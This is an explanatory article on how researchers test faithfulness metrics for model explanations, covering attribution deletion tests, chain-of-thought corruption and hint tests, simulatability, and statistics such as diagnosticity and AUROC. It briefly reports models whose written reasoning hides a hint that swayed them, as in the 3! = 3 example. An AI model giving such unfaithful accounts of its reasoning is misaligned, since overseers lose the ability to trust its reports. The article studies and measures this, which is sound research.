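# How to check that a faithfulness metric itself tracks faithfulness

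## What faithfulness metrics measure and why they need testing

A faithfulness metric scores an explanation of a machine-learning model's output by how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Researchers use these metrics to compare explanation methods, to decide how far they can trust the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers, and, more recently, as training targets. The process that produces an output is a computation over millions or billions of learned numbers, which nobody can interpret directly, so researchers have to measure faithfulness indirectly, mostly by changing something and observing what the model does. These measurements can be wrong even when the scores look normal, so researchers also need validation studies, or meta-evaluations, which test the metric itself.

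### Faithful, plausible, correct

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the definitions the field usually uses. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either one without the other. For example, a text generator attached to a model and trained on human-written explanations will learn to produce convincing reasons, but nothing ensures that those reasons match how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the harm with a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge will believe it.

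Usefulness is also a poor stand-in for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words behind each of a model's answers. It actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users will do better with this system than without it, because they can use the nicer-looking highlights to judge when to trust the answer. Yet every highlight misrepresents what the model did.

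Faithfulness also doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. If a model says that a koala is a bear, and explains that people call it a "koala bear", the explanation may be faithful, because the name may be what misled the model. Wrong answers are often the ones people most want explained. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human-supplied correct answers, because these reflect people's ideas of what the model should have done. They also call for measuring faithfulness by degree instead of as yes or no. Every explanation simplifies the model's computation and so departs from it somewhere, which means that a strict standard would reject them all.

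Research on automatic summarisation uses "faithful" differently, to describe a summary whose claims are supported by the source article. *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) presents 889 pairs of summaries in which a person introduced a single error into one of the two. In one pair, about football clubs' quotas of "homegrown" players, the annotator changed "homegrown" to "foreign". Anyone with the article can see that the edited summary is less faithful and check whether a metric scores it lower. An explanation of a model has to be faithful to a computation instead of an article, and nobody can compare the explanation with that computation directly.

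### The explanations that metrics score

An attribution scores each input feature by its contribution to the output. For text, the features are usually tokens, the words and word-pieces that a language model reads, and the scores can be shown as a heat map over the sentence. Some methods use gradients, which describe how the output would change if each token changed slightly. LIME, another common method, perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the outputs. Others use the model's attention weights, internal numbers that set how much one token draws on another.

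Language models can also explain themselves in words. Chain-of-thought (CoT) is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, so it can influence the answer, unlike a self-explanation written afterwards. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) says that a model produces such a self-explanation by the same process as any other output, with no special access to how it reached its prediction. Expressed uncertainty, such as "I'm fairly sure", is also a self-report. Metrics compare the phrase's decisiveness (how confident it sounds to a reader) with the model's intrinsic confidence (how consistently it gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly).

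### How the main metrics work

For attributions, two standard metrics come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model assigns to its original answer on the input *x*, and let *r* be the tokens that the attribution ranks highest. Then:

comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone)

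Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of the model's answer falls when the top tokens are deleted, and sufficiency is how much it falls when only those tokens are kept. If the top tokens really drove the answer, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low. Say a model rates a film review as positive with probability 0.90. The probability falls to 0.40 without the words "amazingly well" and to 0.85 with only those words, so comprehensiveness is 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.05. DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens to avoid choosing one cut-off.

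Deletion tests like these rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, which includes the idea that parts of the input contribute independently. In text, they often don't. If a review contains both "superb" and "masterpiece", deleting either may not change the model's prediction, because the other is enough, even though the model used both.

The following example, including its numbers, is invented to illustrate the tests for CoT. A model reads the question "Is a koala a bear?", writes "Koalas are marsupials, so they are not bears", and answers "No" with probability 0.98.

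*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four corruption tests, which damage or rewrite the CoT and then ask for the answer again. One of them, early answering, cuts the text short. If the answer stays the same, the missing part made no difference to it. Lanham and colleagues cut after each sentence in turn and counted how often the answer still matched. Zaman and Srivastava (2025, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*) keep the first third of the characters and use the drop in the answer's probability as a score. The first third of the koala sentence is "Koalas are mars". If the probability of "No" falls only from 0.98 to 0.97 after the cut, the score is 0.01 and the explanation looks unfaithful.

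The adding-mistakes test puts an error into one step of the model's written reasoning and lets the model continue from there. In an algebra problem from Lanham and colleagues, the model had to take 24% of 30%. With the 24 changed to 20, it got 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. The mistake changed the answer, which suggests that the model was using its written reasoning.

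In a paraphrasing test, a second model rewords the CoT but keeps the content, and the original model's answer should stay the same. If the answer changes, the exact phrasing may have carried information that a human reader would miss.

The filler-token test replaces the whole CoT with rows of dots. Lanham and colleagues used it to test whether the extra computing time alone raised accuracy, and found that it did not. Later studies, such as Zaman and Srivastava's, used the same replacement to score single explanations. They rate an explanation as more faithful the more the answer's probability drops when dots replace it.

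A hint test adds a hint to the prompt and checks whether a model swayed by the hint mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version in which researchers run a multiple-choice question with and without the hint, keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option, and have another language model judge whether the CoT mentions the hint. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) give an example of a failure in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. A model correctly works out that 3! is 6, but when told that the suggested answer is 3, it writes that 3! = 3 and doesn't mention the suggestion. The counterfactual mention test works the same way, but inserts a word into the input instead of a hint.

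Simulatability measures how well an observer, called the simulator, can predict the model's output with the help of the explanation. The simulator may be a person or another language model. The usual score is the simulator's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. For example, a small simulator that has often seen the phrase "koala bear" might guess that the model will answer "Yes", then correctly predict "No" once it is given the explanation. Its accuracy on this case rises from 0 to 1, so the score is 1, the maximum.

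The explanation "they are not bears" reveals the answer to the simulator. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) checks for this by testing whether the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone. It averages the gain separately for explanations that leak the answer and those that do not, then averages the two results. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) instead tests the observer on related inputs. Someone who has read the koala explanation should be able to predict the model's answer to "Is a wombat a bear?"

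CC-SHAP, Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, leaves the explanation intact. It uses Shapley values, which divide a result among its contributors. It hides many different subsets of the input tokens and averages how much each token changes the probability of the output. This gives one set of contributions for the answer and one for each token of the explanation. CC-SHAP rescales each set so that its absolute values sum to 1, averages the sets for the explanation's tokens, and takes the cosine similarity between that average and the answer's set. A score of 1 means that the input tokens contributed to the answer and the explanation in the same proportions, and the lowest possible score is −1. For example, the koala question can be split into three pieces, "Is", "koala" and "bear". If their shares are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the answer, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for the explanation, the score is 0.56.

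### A low score has two possible causes

The same sentence now has three scores.

| Metric | Comparison | Score | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Probability of "No" after the full sentence (0.98) and after "Koalas are mars" (0.97) | 0.01 | Unfaithful |
| Simulatability | Simulator's accuracy with the explanation (1) and without it (0) | 1 | As good as possible |
| CC-SHAP | Input contributions to the answer and to the explanation | 0.56 | In between |

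(Zaman and Srivastava apply simulatability to explanations that follow the answer and early answering to CoT, but the arithmetic works for either.)

Which score is right depends on what happened inside the model, and all three numbers are consistent with two explanations. If the model had learned that koalas are marsupials and this fact settled the answer before it wrote anything, the sentence is a true account and early answering got it wrong. Lanham and colleagues allow for this possibility, noting that reasoning can be faithful even when it comes after the conclusion is fixed. If the model had instead memorised "a koala is not a bear" as trivia and the fact about marsupials played no part in its answer, early answering was right and simulatability gave a perfect score to a made-up reason.

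A low faithfulness score may mean that the explanation is unfaithful or that the metric is bad, and we cannot tell which from the score alone.

High scores have the same problem. Zaman and Srivastava told a model in the prompt that Satchel Paige, the baseball player, plays hurling, and then asked whether he plays baseball. After a sentence of reasoning that repeated the claim about hurling, the model gave "No" a probability of 0.96. After only the first third of that sentence, "Satchel Paige profess", the probability was 0.05. The score is the difference, 0.91. Although this looks like strong evidence that the model relied on its reasoning, the prompt still contained the claim about hurling, which was enough to answer "No". The cut-off word may have lowered the probability instead. Zaman and Srivastava warn that truncated text can be out-of-distribution, or unlike the text the model trained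 on, and the model's reaction to such an input may be uninformative.

Simulatability has a related problem. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that several kinds of explanation only slightly improved the predictions of language-model simulators. The explanations may have contained little useful information, or the simulators may have solved the task themselves and paid the explanations little attention. Poché and colleagues lean towards the second interpretation. On several datasets, simulators given only the task description and the class names already scored above 0.7, on samples chosen so that always giving the correct label would score 0.5.

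### How far the metrics disagree in practice

Faithfulness metrics often give different results, so we can't assume that they measure the same thing. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, compared four attributions for one sentence from a film review, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranked LIME's attribution last, while a metric that counts how many top-ranked words must be removed before the model changes its decision ranked it first. Another attribution, which measures the effect of leaving out each word in turn, was ranked first by sufficiency and last by the other metric.

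The spread is as wide for explanations in words. Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests and CC-SHAP on 11 models and five tasks. For one model, LLaMA 2-7b, on one dataset of logical inferences, the share of explanations that counted as faithful ran from 1% on the hint test to 65% on the counterfactual mention test. On the same data, GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 100% on the hint test and on paraphrasing, and 0% on early answering, adding mistakes and filler tokens. GPT-2 hardly reacts to edits of any kind, and the first two tests reward an unchanged answer while the other three penalise it. All five scores therefore reflect GPT-2's insensitivity to edits rather than the faithfulness of its explanations.

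Some of the variation is noise. A model can give different answers and explanations on different runs with the same input, and *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that a single run should therefore never count as definitive evidence. When Parcalabescu and Frank repeated their tests three times on 100 examples, most of the scores changed considerably. CC-SHAP scores varied much less, though consistent scores can still be wrong.

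These disagreements have practical effects. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used faithfulness scores to choose which of a model's explanations to include as examples in its prompts. Two metrics disagreed enough that the choice of metric changed which explanations were included and how much they helped.

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude from their results that none of these tests, including their own, measures faithfulness. The tests measure self-consistency, which is whether a model's outputs fit together, and the outputs could fit together even if the model computed its answers and its explanations by quite separate routes. They seem right about what the tests observe, but the scores may still be useful. A mercury thermometer measures the length of a column of metal, and we trust it because somebody checked that the length tracks temperature.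 We likewise need to check whether self-consistency tracks faithfulness, and for which models and tasks.

### No ground truth to check against

A faithfulness metric has nothing obvious to be checked against. Lanham and colleagues had no separate way to learn the model's real reasoning process, so they could not say how much weight each of their tests deserved, which they name as a key limitation of their study. Asking people does not help, according to Jacovi and Goldberg, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it. Six years later, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) and *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) still treat the existing metrics as proxies with no gold standard.

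Even a rough outside reference can help reveal a problem with a metric. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a test of several new metrics on two models, which the study had already ranked by faithfulness using labels for what their CoTs put into words. One metric, which measured how far the answer shifts when the CoT is removed, clearly separated the two models but ranked them in the opposite order. Without the labels, this result would naturally have been read as a finding about the models rather than a problem with the metric. Because the labels are themselves only a proxy for faithfulness, the result is a strong reason to distrust the metric but not proof that it is wrong.

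To test a faithfulness metric, researchers need pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful than the other, but knowing that seems to require a metric that already works. Chan and colleagues describe this circular problem and address it by constructing pairs in which one explanation is very likely to be more faithful. Researchers have developed four kinds of test that avoid the problem in different ways.

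- **Controlled degradation** makes an explanation worse on purpose and checks that its score falls. Chan and colleagues went to the extreme and set real attributions against random numbers. The share of pairs that a metric puts in the right order estimates what they call its diagnosticity.
- **Planted ground truth** starts from a case built so that the cause of the output is known in advance. Zaman and Srivastava, for instance, gave models false facts that lead to a known answer for a known reason.
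- **Agreement with human judgment** compares scores with people's ratings. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies in full when the raters have to guess at a model's inner workings. It has less force when they judge something visible on the page, such as whether a text mentions a hint.
- **Stress tests** change something that should leave the score alone, such as the symbol used as filler, or something that should move it, and check that the metric behaves accordingly.

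None of the four gives access to the process itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that when recent validation studies label one explanation faithful and another unfaithful, the labels hold only relative to the tasks and interventions used in those studies. If a metric passes a test on edited facts about baseball players, it takes a further argument to extend that result to a model reasoning freely about something else.

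## How to score a metric against cases with known answers

When researchers know which explanation in each case is more faithful, they usually summarize a metric's performance with diagnosticity, AUROC, F1 or Cohen's kappa. These scores can give very different impressions of the same metric, mostly because they handle ties, rare cases and cut-offs differently.

### Diagnosticity

Chan and colleagues define the diagnosticity of a faithfulness metric *F* as a probability:

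D(*F*) = P(*F* ranks *u* above *v*, given that *u* is more faithful than *v*)

Here *u* and *v* are two explanations of the same output. The estimate of D(*F*) is the share of such pairs that the metric orders correctly, so a perfect metric gets 1.

Some of the pairs may have the wrong label. Suppose that *u* is the more faithful explanation in all but a share ε of them, and that the metric ranks *u* first in a share *Q* of those exceptions. The measured figure is then (1 − ε)D + ε*Q*, which differs from D by ε(*Q* − D). Since *Q* and D both lie between 0 and 1, the error can't be larger than ε. If at most 5% of the labels are wrong and the measured figure is 0.75, D is between 0.70 and 0.80, plus or minus sampling error. This bound relies on a judgment about ε. Chan and colleagues argue that ε is small for their pairs, but they have no way to measure it.

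Diagnosticity also depends on how hard the pairs are to distinguish. A metric that reliably separates a real attribution from random numbers may be useless for choosing between two decent attributions.

### What to do with ties

Many metrics output only yes or no, so they often give both explanations in a pair the same score. For example, a hypothetical metric might rank 20 of 100 pairs correctly, rank 10 wrongly, and tie on the other 70.

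| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Diagnosticity |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 20 / 100 | 0.20 |
| Give half credit | (20 + 35) / 100 | 0.55 |
| Leave them out | 20 / 30 | 0.67 |

Depending on how a study scores ties, the same metric can look far worse than a coin flip, slightly better than one, or fairly good. Chan and colleagues count ties as failures, and one yes/no metric in their study scored only about 0.08, largely because deleting a single token left the model's decision unchanged for up to 86% of attributions. Zaman and Srivastava give ties half credit, and the yes/no metrics they tested mostly scored close to 0.5. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable.

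Half credit for ties is the better default, because a metric that assigns scores at random then gets 0.5 on average, however often it ties. But a metric that always ties also gets 0.5, so a study should report the share of ties too. In the invented example, all the evidence comes from 30 pairs, and a fair coin tossed 30 times lands heads at least 20 times about 5% of the time.

Leaving ties out is risky because a metric can then score better by avoiding hard cases. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) showed this in *Ties Matter* with machine translation metrics, which researchers test by correlating their scores with human ratings. They rounded one metric's scores into a few buckets. For some source sentences, all the translations then had the same score, so the correlation was undefined and the standard calculation dropped those sentences from the average. The metric's average correlation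 rose by a large margin even though rounding only removed information.

### AUROC, F1 and kappa

Researchers often have explanations labeled faithful or unfaithful that don't come in pairs. In this case, they can score the metric with AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen faithful explanation a higher score than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, with ties counted as half.

AUROC resembles diagnosticity, but the two explanations it compares usually come from different questions, which can change the result greatly. If a metric scores the faithful and unfaithful explanations 0.9 and 0.8 for one question, and 0.3 and 0.2 for another, its diagnosticity is 1. Its AUROC is 0.75, because the second question's faithful explanation scores below the first question's unfaithful one. If ten questions followed this pattern, with no overlap between their score ranges, diagnosticity would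 still be 1 but AUROC would be 0.55.

AUROC takes no account of how common unfaithful explanations are or where a user would set the cut-off for raising an alarm, but both affect how often an alarm is correct. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark of CoTs with human labels, and *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) analyses 1,303 of them. Annotators had marked 233 of the 514 CoTs with wrong answers as unfaithful, but only 107 of the 789 with right answers. If a detector caught 80% of unfaithful CoTs and wrongly flagged 20% of faithful ones in both groups, 77% of its alarms would be correct among the wrong answers, but only 39% among the right answers.

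F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of unfaithful cases that raise an alarm). It depends on the cut-off and on how common unfaithful cases are, so an F1 score means little without the base rate. A detector that flags every CoT provides no information, yet on these data it would get an F1 of 0.62 for the wrong answers and 0.24 for the right ones. The choice of target class matters just as much. If the task is to find the *faithful* CoTs among the right answers, labelling everything faithful gives an F1 of 0.93.

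Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels, such as a metric's verdicts and a person's, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement that two independent raters would reach if they used each label as often as these two do. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared two automatic classifiers of hint-test results. On one type of hint, they agreed in 82.3% of cases and kappa was 0.35. On another, they agreed in only 80.8% of cases, but kappa was 0.42. Both classifiers used the label "faithful" more often for the first type, so the agreement expected by chance was higher there.

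Kappa can even be negative when agreement is high, which statisticians call a paradox. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes it. If two raters call the same 90 of 100 explanations faithful, and each calls a different five of the remaining ten unfaithful, they agree 90% of the time and kappa is −0.05. The low value is informative here because the raters never agreed on an unfaithful case. Kappa alone can't show whether one label is rare or the raters are poor, so a study should print the full table of counts beside it. A high kappa doesn't show that either rater is right, because both may make the same mistake.

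### Scores well below chance

A metric with an AUROC of 0.5 can't separate faithful from unfaithful explanations, while one with an AUROC of 0.35 does separate them but tends to score the unfaithful ones higher.

Angdembay and colleagues found that a step-removal metric usually scored unfaithful CoTs higher than faithful ones. The metric deletes each step of a CoT in turn and averages how much the answer's probability changes. A larger change is supposed to mean a more faithful CoT, but the AUROC was 0.349, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.305 to 0.389. Reversing the scale, so that a smaller change counts as more faithful, gives 0.651.

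It makes sense to check a result like this for clerical errors first. Angdembay and colleagues found one in the benchmark's documentation, which had swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, but it did not affect the faithfulness labels. They also recalculated the AUROC directly from the benchmark's stored scores and got 0.348. The fault is therefore probably in the theory behind the metric. They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can recover its answer when a step is missing.

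A reversed metric needs to be tested on new data, because choosing its direction after seeing the results guarantees a score of at least 0.5.

What a low diagnosticity means depends on how ties are scored. If ties get half credit, 0.20 would mean that the metric usually ranks the two explanations in the wrong order. If ties count as failures, it may only mean that the metric usually gives both explanations the same score.

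### Baselines, intervals and subgroups

A metric can beat chance without measuring faithfulness, so a validation study should run some trivial baselines on the same cases. In the data that Angdembay and colleagues analysed, the number of steps in a CoT predicted unfaithfulness with an AUROC of 0.575, and whether the answer was wrong predicted it with an AUROC of 0.696. Wrongness can't be used as a detector without already knowing the right answers, but this baseline shows that a metric could score about 0.70 here just by tracking accuracy, which is more than the reversed step-removal metric scored.

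Baselines can also expose a bad test. Machine-translation researchers include "sentinel" metrics in their comparisons, including one that uses only the source text, not the translation. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), this sentinel ranked 25th under three ways of scoring the metrics but 13th under a fourth. A metric that ignores the translation shouldn't rank in the middle, so the fourth method must be rewarding something other than the ability to judge translations. The equivalent for faithfulness would be a metric that uses only the question, or only the length of the explanation.

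Confidence intervals should account for dependence between cases, which are rarely independent because several explanations may concern the same question or come from the same model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for a reading-comprehension benchmark in which many questions share a passage. Once he allowed for this grouping, the standard error was 3.05 times as large.

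The usual remedy is to resample whole groups. A bootstrap draws many new samples from the data, with replacement, and uses the spread of the results as the margin of error. When Angdembay and colleagues drew individual CoTs, they got an interval of 0.611 to 0.695 for the reversed step-removal metric. When they instead drew whole combinations of model and subject area, the interval widened to 0.575 to 0.728, so the result still held, but by a much smaller margin.

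If every model answers every question, each explanation belongs to two groups: its model and its question. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, shows that an ordinary bootstrap then badly underestimates the uncertainty, and recommends resampling the rows and columns (here, models and questions) separately. With 4 models and 500 questions there are 2,000 explanations, but any estimate of how much models differ rests on only 4 models. Differences between models contribute part of the variance in an average score, and by Owen's formula the ordinary bootstrap would understate that part by a factor of more than 500.

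Pooled results can also hide differences between subgroups, or create an effect that none of them has. Wrongness, for example, has an AUROC of 0.696 on all the answers together, but among the wrong answers alone it is the same for every CoT, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The step-removal metric was misleading on right answers, where it scored 0.333, and uninformative on wrong ones, where it scored 0.470 and the interval included 0.5. Results can change with language too. In *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026), one detector's AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.48 when it was moved across languages.

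### Three jobs for a metric

People use faithfulness metrics to rank explanations from one model, to rank models by how faithful their explanations are, and to judge a single explanation. A metric that works well for one of these uses can fail for another.

In an invented example, model A gives unfaithful explanations 30% of the time and model B 50% of the time. A metric flags 65% of the unfaithful explanations and 35% of the faithful ones, whichever model they come from, so it flags 44% of A's explanations and 50% of B's. With 2,000 explanations from each model, that gap is far too large to be due to chance, and the metric correctly ranks A as more faithful. Yet it is wrong about 35% of individual explanations, and more than half of those it flags from A are faithful.

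If the metric flagged 50% of A's faithful explanations instead of 35%, perhaps because A reacts more strongly to edits, it would still separate A's faithful explanations from its unfaithful ones better than chance. But it would flag about 55% of A's explanations overall, and so rank A below B. Measuring diagnosticity within each model would miss this problem.

Testing whether a metric ranks models correctly is also hard because there are usually few models to rank. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five language-model judges' rankings of nine systems with a ranking based on human votes. The rank correlations ranged from 0.167 to 0.889, but random mistakes could have produced every one of them. In Young's study, the two classifiers' rankings of 12 models had a correlation of 0.67, with a confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90.

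The choice of models also matters. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that including systems of widely differing quality can inflate a correlation, even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) reports that translation metrics' correlation with human ratings reached 0.9 across a large set of systems, but was sometimes negative among the best four. Similarly, a faithfulness metric that separates a very weak model from a strong one may not help you choose between two strong ones.

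Judging a single explanation is usually the hardest task for a metric, because there is no second explanation to compare it with and no average to smooth out errors. In *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), language models that judged mathematical answers ranked other models consistently but often got up to a fifth of individual judgments wrong. To judge single explanations, a metric needs a cut-off that works across questions, which the metric with a diagnosticity of 1 and an AUROC of 0.55 lacks. The test should use separately labelled explanations, with unfaithful ones about as common as they will be in use, and report precision and recall at a cut-off fixed in advance.

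## Random explanations, noise and removed features: testing attribution metrics

Controlled degradation suits attributions well because scores for words or pixels are easy to spoil. Researchers can replace the scores with random numbers, or disturb the input or the model and recompute the attribution. These tests have exposed several weak metrics, but most attribution metrics work by deleting features, which causes problems that the tests can miss.

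### Real attributions against random numbers

Chan and colleagues built each test pair from one text, drawn at random from a dataset. They recorded the model's prediction for the text and scored its tokens with one of six attribution methods, chosen at random. For the other half of the pair, they gave the same tokens random scores between 0 and 1. They then checked whether the real attribution did better than the random one on each metric. They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets (sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews and news articles) and two models (the language model BERT and a simpler convolutional network, or CNN).

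| Metric | What it measures | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Average model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Fall in probability when the top tokens are gone | 0.77 | 0.76 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | Fall in probability when only the top tokens remain | 0.74 | 0.75 | 5 |
| Monotonicity | Whether probability rises in step with importance as tokens return, least important first | 0.73 | 0.75 | 87 |
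| Importance–probability correlation | Whether deleting a more important token lowers the probability more | 0.67 | 0.71 | 87 |
| Fraction of tokens | Share of top tokens to delete before the decision changes | 0.68 | 0.64 | 39 |
| Most informative token | Whether deleting the top token changes the decision | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1 |

The last metric's figures are so low mainly because ties counted as failures. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did about as well as any other metric and needed only five runs of the model per explanation, so Chan and colleagues recommend these two.

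The design assumes that a real attribution is nearly always more faithful than random numbers. Chan and colleagues argue that attribution methods draw on the model's behaviour and random numbers don't, but a method can draw on that behaviour and still describe it badly. Comprehensiveness failed on about a quarter of the pairs, and the test can't show how many of these failures came from the metric and how many from the attribution methods. To separate the two, researchers need a model with planted features, where they know in advance which inputs matter.

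Ranking real attribution methods above random numbers is an easy test for a metric, yet some metrics fail it. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, compared nine attribution methods for images with three dummies that ignore the model: random values, an edge detector, and a fixed blob in the middle of the picture. None of the six faithfulness metrics they tested consistently ranked the dummies low across models and datasets. Two metrics ranked the random values well on one type of model. Another ranked the blob best on one dataset and worst on another. The blob's high rank may be partly justified, since photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and the model probably relies on that area too.

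### Small disturbances and large ones

In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) test metrics with a framework called MetaQuantus. It disturbs either the input image or the model's learned weights, then computes and scores the attribution again, without pairing a better explanation with a worse one. The metric's scores should stay about the same after a minor disturbance, which leaves the model's predicted class unchanged, and fall after a disruptive one, which changes the predicted class. For example, minor noise might shift each pixel by at most 0.001, and disruptive noise by up to 1.

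MetaQuantus combines four numbers, each between 0 and 1:

- **Similar scores after minor disturbances:** the average p-value from a statistical test that compares the scores before and after. A high p-value means that the test found little difference.
- **Different scores after disruptive disturbances:** 1 minus the average p-value.
- **Stable ranking after minor disturbances:** the share of attribution methods that keep their rank.
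- **Lower scores after disruptive disturbances:** the share of scores that fall.

The average of the four numbers is the metric's meta-consistency score. On ImageNet, a large photo dataset, Pixel-Flipping scored highest of ten metrics. It removes pixels in order of importance and tracks the model's output. With disturbed weights, its four numbers were 0.515, 1.000, 0.719 and 0.863, which average 0.774. With disturbed images, the average was 0.623, so its overall score was 0.698. Faithfulness Correlation, which replaces groups of pixels and correlates their total importance with the change in the model's output, scored lowest at 0.480.

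A metric that returned random numbers would get an overall score of about 0.46, barely below that of Faithfulness Correlation. Its p-values would average 0.5, so the first two components would each be 0.5. Another component would be 0.5 because half of the metric's scores would fall after a disruptive disturbance. The last would be about 0.33 because the ImageNet experiment used three attribution methods, and each would keep its rank a third of the time. Most metrics also can't reach a perfect 1, because p-values average about 0.5 when small changes in the scores are as likely to be up as down. Most of the ten metrics scored close to 0.5 on the first component.

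The framework revealed some specific faults. The Pointing Game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a human-drawn outline of the object. Only about 20% of its scores fell after disruptive noise in the image, and only 3% fell after disruptive changes to the model's weights. Hedström and colleagues suggest that the outlines are often so large that even a scattered attribution hits them. Tied scores probably contribute too, because each check can only be a hit or a miss.

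A high meta-consistency score doesn't mean that a metric measures faithfulness. Sparseness scored 0.636, well above Faithfulness Correlation, even though it only measures how unevenly an attribution's scores are spread and doesn't run the model. Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric may not be valid. It's also unclear that scores should always fall after a disruptive disturbance. An attribution method may accurately describe a scrambled model, and a good metric should then still give it a high score.

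### Explanations written with inputs missing

Researchers can also degrade written explanations by withholding information from the generator. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The premise was a photograph. One model chose the label, and a separate text generator wrote the explanation, normally from the photograph, the hypothesis and the label. The researchers then gave the generator only one of these three inputs. Explanations written with so little information should score lower.

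The test covered leakage-adjusted simulatability and two other faithfulness metrics. Label–rationale association checks whether noise in the input affects the label and the explanation to a similar degree. The counterfactual metric, which Sia and colleagues introduced, involves rewriting the hypothesis to fit the explanation and running the model again. For instance, if the hypothesis is "The dog is barking at the girl" and the explanation is "The dog is an animal", the new hypothesis is "The animal is barking at the girl". A model that labels the first hypothesis true should also label the second true. Sia and colleagues also included METEOR, which measures how closely an explanation's wording matches that of a human-written one.

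| Metric | All three inputs | Hypothesis only | Photograph only | Label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage-adjusted simulatability | 0.047 | −0.035 | −0.063 | 0.068 |
| Label–rationale association | 0.788 | 0.561 | 0.298 | 0.630 |
| Counterfactual metric | 0.126 | −0.200 | −0.055 | −0.245 |
| METEOR | 0.245 | 0.233 | 0.120 | 0.097 |

Leakage-adjusted simulatability failed because it gave its highest score to explanations written from the label alone. These explanations probably reveal the label through their form. For example, "A is not a B" usually accompanies the label "contradiction". The metric is designed to correct for this leakage, but the correction may not work when most explanations leak the label.

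The other two faithfulness metrics passed, but so did METEOR, which has no access to the model. Hiding inputs made the explanations both less faithful and less like human ones, so a metric could pass by measuring plausibility. A stricter test would make explanations less faithful without making them less convincing.

### Deletion produces unfamiliar inputs

When a metric deletes features, the damaged input is often out-of-distribution. A language model trained on whole sentences may never have seen one with every fifth word missing, and an image model may never have seen a photograph full of grey holes. If the model's confidence falls, the deleted features may have been important, or the input may just be unfamiliar to the model. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) argues that a model is unlikely to process the damaged text in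 the same way as the original.

This complicates Chan and colleagues' results. They suggest that comprehensiveness worked especially well on BERT because BERT interprets each token in the light of all the others, so deleting a few important ones disrupts the whole context. But that disruption also makes the result hard to interpret. Its effect would largely cancel out if both attributions in a pair led to equally strange inputs, but not if one removes a tidy phrase and the other removes scattered words that hold the sentence together.

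Deleting a feature sometimes fails to remove its information. Painting pixels black does nothing where the background is already black. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) replaced the pixels along an edge with the dataset's average colour, and the edge remained visible with a different contrast. A text model may give the same answer to an empty input as to the original, so deleting any number of words may not change its decision.

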